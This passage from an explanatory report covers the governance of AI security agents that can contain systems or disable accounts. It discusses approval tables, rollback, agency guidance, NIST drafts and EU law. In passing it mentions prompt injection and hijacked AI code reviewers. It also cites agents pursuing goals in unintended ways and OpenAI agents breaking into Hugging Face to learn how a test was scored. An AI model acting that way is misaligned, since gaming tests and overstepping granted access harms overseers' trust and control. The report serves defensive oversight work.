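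In the acceptance test described earlier, analysts record their own verdict before they see the tool's. The same order could work for containment requests if the analyst also sees what the computer is for and who uses it. Recording a verdict first takes longer than clicking "approve", so it is only practical when requests are few.

The organisation can plant false requests, as Bono did, to check whether the reviews work. If one request in 50 is a plant, an analyst who handles 12 an hour will see about two in an eight-hour shift. Approving a plant should have no effect on any real system. A team that approves half of its plants needs fewer requests, better evidence or a tool that attempts less. Each organisation has to measure this for itself because few studies have tested how different ways of showing a tool's confidence affect analysts' decisions, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment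 for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes.

AI Now is right that adding an approver does not make a powerful agent safe. Approval may still be useful for a tool with few powers, if the approver has time and independent evidence.

### Which actions should wait for a person

*Governing Autonomous Response*, by the security company Vijilan, recommends automating the narrowest and most easily reversed actions first. It also recommends that each organisation keep a written list of who must authorise each action, based on the kind of system and the level of confidence.

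Whoever writes such a list has to weigh the harm of a mistaken action, how easily somebody can reverse it, and what an attacker could do during the wait for approval. The table gives one possible version, with initial time limits that an organisation should adjust after rehearsals.

| Rule | Example | Evidence shown to the reviewer | Time limit | If nobody answers | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
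| Act and notify | End an employee's session after an odd login and require a new sign-in | Login details and the employee's recent logins | Review by the next working day | The employee signs in again | SOC manager |
| Act and notify | Isolate an office laptop that is encrypting shared files | The program responsible, the files affected and a second, independent signal | Review within four hours | The laptop stays isolated and the user gets a spare | SOC manager |
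| Act briefly pending review | Suspend a payroll manager's account that has begun to change bank details | The changes made, recent logins and any payments due that day | 30 minutes | The account reopens, but cannot make payments or change bank details | Incident lead on duty |
| Wait for approval | Isolate a hospital's patient-records server | Signs of attack, the wards that depend on the server, and narrower options | 10 minutes | The server stays on, and the tool blocks only the suspicious connection | Hospital director on duty |
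| Wait for approval | Erase an infected computer that is already isolated | Proof that investigators have a copy of its contents | One working day | The computer stays isolated | Incident lead on duty |

The default matters most at night and during a large attack, when a request is most likely to go unanswered. If the default were always to do nothing, an intruder could flood the reviewers with false alarms until the important request expired. The same flood could shut down the hospital's server if the tool always acted without an answer. For urgent cases that need a person's approval, the table therefore sets the default to a smaller restriction that hinders the attacker but leaves most of the service running. The tool should also call a second person before the time runs out.

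Ten minutes is short for a decision about a hospital server, but it uses up a third of the average breakout time. The director can decide that quickly only if the hospital has agreed beforehand which services can run on paper, and for how long. Erasing the computer is irreversible, and it can wait much longer because the isolated machine doesn't threaten anything else in the meantime.

The last column is included because organisations often leave it blank. One security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. In a survey reported by SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, 50% of organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable, 21% say it depends on severity, and nearly 18% have no clear answer. It is unfair to blame a decision-maker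 who had 90 seconds and no real authority to refuse. For automatic actions, the person who approved the rule should answer for its results. An approver should answer for a decision only if the organisation gave them the time, the evidence and the right to say no.

### Undoing a containment action

In Defender, an operator can release a device or re-enable an account from the incident page or from a central list called the Action center. Microsoft warns that restoring either too early could let the attacker resume. Before re-enabling an account, the team should change the account's password, end its open sessions and find out how the attacker got in. It should check a device in the same way before releasing it.

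The team also needs to know which restrictions are still in force. The Action center lists past actions but not their current state, which appears in a separate activities list that is still in preview. When a company copies its accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID, Defender disables both copies of an account, so whoever restores it should check both.

Other software can reverse a restriction by accident. Microsoft gives the example of an automated job that keeps all current employees' accounts enabled. During an attack, that job could re-enable an account that Defender had just suspended. An organisation should look for such jobs before turning the feature on, and make them skip any account that a security tool has disabled.

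Restoring access does not undo all the harm caused by losing it. A hospital can reconnect a server in a minute, but its patients will still have had their operations postponed, and a factory may have to throw away a spoiled batch. When an organisation decides how reversible an action is, it should count these losses as well as the time needed to restore access.

The organisation should also rehearse the release at an inconvenient hour with the people who would be on duty then. A rehearsal may show that the only person with the right to release a server has an account that the tool could disable, or that nobody on the night shift has that right. If restoring the payroll manager's account takes six hours on a Sunday, the 30-minute suspension in the table would last six hours, and the organisation should reconsider whether the tool may impose it without approval.

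## Government guidance and law on AI security tools

An organisation deciding whether an AI tool may disable accounts has plenty of official advice to draw on, but few legal duties that settle the question. The advice comes mostly from government cybersecurity agencies, and following it is voluntary. EU law imposes duties mainly on the companies that make security products, and most of those duties do not begin until December 2027.

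The fullest advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May and urged organisations to implement it, but it creates no legal duty. The guidance covers agents built on language models in any kind of work, so a security team has to work out how it applies to its own tools.

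### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario rather than a measurement. All five apply to a tool that can disable accounts.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. An attacker could similarly exploit a tool that needs only to disable accounts but can also reset passwords and appoint administrators.

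Design and configuration risks come from how the organisation sets up the agent. For example, a system might check an agent's permissions when the agent starts but not before each action. An agent allowed to disable administrators' accounts during one emergency could then keep that right for months.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended. The agencies imagine an agent that has to keep a server running and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. A tool told to reduce the number of compromised accounts could disable every account with an unusual login. In a real case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored.

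Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. For example, one agent may misread a log line and pass its conclusion to a second agent, which disables an account without verifying that conclusion. Accountability risks arise when nobody can later determine which component or person caused an action. The agencies note that an agent's logs can be too long and repetitive to be useful, and that the same prompt can produce different actions on different occasions.

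### Applying the advice to a tool that disables accounts

The agencies' two firmest recommendations are never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of the second would exclude most SOC agents, because security logs contain personal data and some actions, such as disabling a hospital pharmacist's account, are not low-risk. But the guidance also includes controls for "high stakes actions", which would be unnecessary if no agent took them. The agencies also advise organisations in the conclusion to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later use agents for riskier ones. The agencies do not explain how to reconcile these statements.

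Their advice on access is more specific. Each agent should have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and a register should list every approved agent so that the system can refuse all others. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs. In the example, the tool would request a credential for each account before disabling it, and that credential would not let it create or re-enable accounts or appoint administrators.

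The team could first let the tool read a limited set of logs and recommend which accounts to disable, then let it disable ordinary accounts once a person has approved each request. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages like these and reducing it after failures. They also advise organisations to consider whether something simpler than an agent would do the job. A fixed rule that ends a session after a login from an unknown device may be enough for many accounts.

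The table shows how far the guidance goes on the main questions about such a tool.

| Question | What the agencies recommend | What the organisation still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts may the tool reach? | Only those its task requires | Whether the task includes administrators, doctors or payroll staff |
| When must a person approve? | Before any high-impact action, under rules set by people and not by the agent | Whether disabling one account is high-impact |
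| What should the tool do when uncertain? | Stop and refer the case to a person | How much uncertainty is too much, and what happens if nobody answers |
| When may it act more independently? | In stages, after continuous evaluation | The acceptable error rate and the length of each stage |
| How reversible must its actions be? | Safeguards should reflect impact, likelihood and reversibility | Whether to count the work lost while an account is disabled |
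| Who is responsible for a mistake? | Someone the organisation has clearly named | Which person, and with what authority |

The agencies do not define "high-impact", so two hospitals could both follow the guidance and adopt opposite rules for the same kind of account. This flexibility is useful because an office worker and a pharmacist on a night shift need different rules. But it also means that if a vendor claims to follow the guidance, a buyer still knows little about when the product will act.

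The advice to stop when uncertain is harder to apply to a security tool than to most agents. Stopping a purchasing agent delays an order, but stopping a security agent may let an intruder keep using an account. The organisation therefore needs a temporary restriction like those in the decision table for containment.

Some of the checks the agencies suggest are also weaker in security work. They recommend that redundant agents check each other's outputs, but this helps little if the agents all read the same log line and an attacker wrote it. Their advice to confirm important facts against several sources is safer, provided the attacker cannot write to all of them. The agencies admit that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This supports giving an agent little authority at first, but it also means an organisation has weaker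 evidence for deciding whether to give it more.

### NIST's draft advice on AI in defence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft that deals directly with AI as a defensive tool. NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as containing incidents and assigning responsibilities. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adds notes to these outcomes on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It also gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for each of these purposes, though NIST acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

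For cyber defence, the guidance gives the highest priority to deciding who is responsible. An organisation should make a person accountable for an AI system's actions, define responsibilities for steps such as automated blocking, and identify the leaders who approve and oversee them. It should also set rules for when people review the AI's output.

Megas and colleagues suggest confidence thresholds to indicate when an output is reliable enough to act on. The organisation would have to test these thresholds first, because some models, such as Canale's small model, assign the same confidence to every answer.

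The draft recommends measuring the tool's precision, its recall (the share of real attacks it catches) and how often people override it. It also recommends checking that a fall in false alarms has not led to more missed attacks. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, so a team would still need to plant false requests to interpret it.

The notes on incidents are more practical. A team should be able to remove a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges quickly, and should decide in advance what will trigger a return to an earlier version. The team should also preserve the agent's inputs, outputs and decisions as evidence. If the defence relies on an outside company's model or data, the team should coordinate with that company during the incident. Before the tool returns to normal service, the team should confirm that its accuracy and false alarm rate are back to expected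 levels.

For the tool that disables accounts, this means somebody on every shift must be able to cancel its credential, and conventional rules must keep raising alerts while the tool is off. The draft does not set an acceptable error rate or specify which actions an agent may take alone.

### Drafts, overlays and agent identity

The profile is still at an early stage. NIST stopped taking comments on 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. In November the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be another draft for public comment. The page's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed the documents it issued before the order.

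The profile is voluntary, but it can still matter to companies that have not adopted it. KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, expects that regulators and others may use it as a benchmark for a company's diligence on cybersecurity.

NIST is also preparing control overlays, which should be more specific. An overlay selects and adapts security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, for a particular kind of system. In a January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST plans five volumes, the last on agents, and aims to finish them all in 2027. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only a concept paper and an outline of the volume on predictive AI. A buyer therefore cannot yet ask a vendor to meet NIST's overlay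 for agents.

NIST refers readers to Revision 4 of its Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, for guidance on agent identity. Those guidelines are final, but NIST wrote them mainly for people who log in to online services, so a team has to work out how they apply to software that acts by itself. The advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners is easier to apply because it directly covers agents' keys, registration and credentials.

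### "Important" products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation that entered into force in December 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It lists some security products as "important", and these face stricter checks. A product's category depends on its core function, so containing an important component does not by itself make a product important. The table gives the categories most relevant to AI security tools.

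| Product | Status under the Act | Assessment required |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds, removes or quarantines malware | Important, class I | Self-assessment if the maker fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| SIEM system | Important, class I | The same |
| System for managing identities or privileged access | Important, class I | The same |
| Firewall, or system that detects or prevents intrusions | Important, class II | An outside body or an EU cybersecurity certificate |
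| Vulnerability scanner, AI code reviewer or penetration tester | Not listed by name | Self-assessment, unless its core function matches a listed category |

In a self-assessment, the maker checks its own product, documents the result and declares that the product complies. Recognised standards are those the EU has accepted as a way to meet the Act's requirements. A suitable EU certification scheme can serve the same purpose. A maker of open-source software in either important class may assess its own product if it publishes the technical documentation.

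The maker of an endpoint product that combines antivirus with intrusion prevention has to establish which is the core function. The answer matters because the maker cannot rely on self-assessment for a class II product. An AI agent sold as part of a SIEM system would probably be assessed as part of that system, while the same agent sold separately might not count as an important product at all. The function of the AI code reviewers that Guan and Kudelski hijacked is not on the list, although some of them held credentials that an attacker could have used to change customers' software.

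The Act may not cover a tool that runs only as a cloud service. It does cover remote processing that the maker provides and the product needs to work, such as the server behind an endpoint program. Standalone cloud services generally fall under NIS2, a separate EU law on network security. The Act also excludes software that nobody supplies commercially. It may take legal advice to determine whether the Act covers a free scanner from a company that also sells a paid version.

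### Duties now and from December 2027

The Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, even to products already on the market. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. The same rules apply to severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into the product or onto users' systems. The malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026 looks like a severe incident of this kind, provided the Act covers the product.

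The remaining duties for makers begin on 11 December 2027. The most serious breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers will have to assess each product's security risks, limit its attack surface, restrict the data it processes to what it needs, and supply security updates for a support period of usually at least five years. The data rule is relevant to cases like the payroll query at Patel's financial firm. Where technically feasible, makers must also separate security updates from new features, which could let a customer accept a fix without a new model.

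The Act is unclear on how it applies to prompt injection. A maker may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and any language model that reads attackers' text can be misled by it. A strict reading could therefore bar most AI security tools from sale. Regulators are more likely to expect the maker to assess the risk and limit what a successful injection can reach, since the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment.

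Products placed on the market before December 2027 must meet the full requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Giving a read-only assistant the right to disable accounts would probably qualify. Replacing its language model might also qualify, depending on how the change affects the product's security.

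The assessment covers the product's own security but not how well it detects intruders. A SIEM system could meet every requirement even if its AI dismissed a large share of real attacks. Buyers therefore need the acceptance test even when the product carries the CE mark, which shows that it complies with EU rules.

### The AI Act and recital 55

The EU's AI Act requires the kind of safeguards that a containment tool needs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can understand such a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and resistance to manipulation.

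The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. An AI tool that isolates a water company's infected computers would therefore normally fall outside this category, even though isolating a computer by mistake might stop a pump. If the same product also monitored water pressure, it would no longer be solely for cybersecurity.

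A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding. The Act defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety, which could cover a security tool that can shut down a pump. The recital makes a court unlikely to classify an ordinary security tool as a safety component, but a company whose tool could injure people by mistake cannot be certain that the exclusion applies.

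A security tool might also be high-risk because the list covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work. A product that scores employees as possible insider threats might qualify, while a tool that only flags a login from an unusual country is much less likely to. Makers have to consider each intended use, and recital 55 does not exempt a product from every category on the list.

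Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties. For the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they begin on 2 August 2028. Even after those dates, Articles 14 and 15 will not apply to a tool that is used solely for cybersecurity and falls outside every other high-risk category. Its buyer can still write the same requirements into a contract, including the right to override the tool and a test of its resistance to manipulation.

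### Three policy positions

The AI Now Institute, the six agencies and the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, all accept that AI agents create new security risks. They disagree about whether to use agents in defence.

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use the coding agents it tested in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It doubts that limiting an agent's autonomy will fully solve prompt injection, because it regards prompt injection as a flaw in the design of language models. It also recommends against any other agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if people use its output to make security decisions. The last condition would rule out even Microsoft's identity agent, which can only read and recommend.

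The agencies also expect AI agents to behave unexpectedly, but conclude that organisations can adopt them gradually. They advise starting with low-risk tasks, restricting access and keeping people in control of high-impact actions. They also recommend putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* places more weight on the benefits. It describes agents as copilots that let overstretched security teams respond faster. It cites a worldwide shortage of more than 4 million cybersecurity workers and a survey in which over 80% of respondents reported burnout. It recommends voluntary guidelines for each sector and technical safeguards, so that regulation does not hold back innovation or American leadership in AI. It also says agents should support human analysts, not replace them.

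AI Now and the agencies disagree most about whether limits outside the model can make an agent safe enough. The attacks on code reviewers support AI Now's view where an agent can run almost any command. However, the CaMeL results suggest that outside limits can control an agent's actions with modest drawbacks, which supports the agencies, although such limits do not prevent false findings.

AI Now is right that an agent's bad advice can do harm even if the agent takes no action, as Bono's trial showed. But the analysts in that trial also missed some malicious emails when they worked without AI, so an organisation needs to compare its people's errors with and without the tool. AI Now's experiment did not make that comparison.

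R Street's argument depends on the claim that defenders are worse off without agents. A shortage of workers shows that defenders need help, but not that agents provide it safely. Tsegai and colleagues found that the number of missed attacks depended heavily on an agent's design, so a badly designed one could make an understaffed team less safe. R Street also wrote its study when Claude 3.7 was a current model, before the Hugging Face intrusion and the published attacks on AI code reviewers. Its case for speed is stronger because intruders now move so quickly.

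The agencies and R Street are closer than they may seem on whether guidance should be voluntary. The agencies' own guidance is voluntary, and in it they argue neither for nor against new laws. R Street's preference for sector-specific advice makes sense for decisions about use, because disabling the same account would cause different harms at a hospital than at an advertising firm.

Voluntary rules are less convincing for basic product security, which customers often cannot inspect. CrowdStrike began staged releases of its detection rules only after the crash of July 2024, and CodeRabbit's customers had little chance of discovering its flaw. These cases support minimum duties for makers, of the kind the Cyber Resilience Act imposes, while leaving customers more freedom to decide how they use the product. Such duties also have costs, especially for small companies that have to pay for an outside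 assessment.

None of the three positions is based on a comparison of similar organisations that do and do not use AI agents in defence. The Cyber Resilience Act may provide some of the missing evidence. It requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to report on trends every two years using the incidents and vulnerabilities that makers disclose. The first report is due by September 2028. The disclosures should show how often attackers exploit security products, but they will probably miss most of the attacks that an AI wrongly dismissed and the accounts it locked by mistake.
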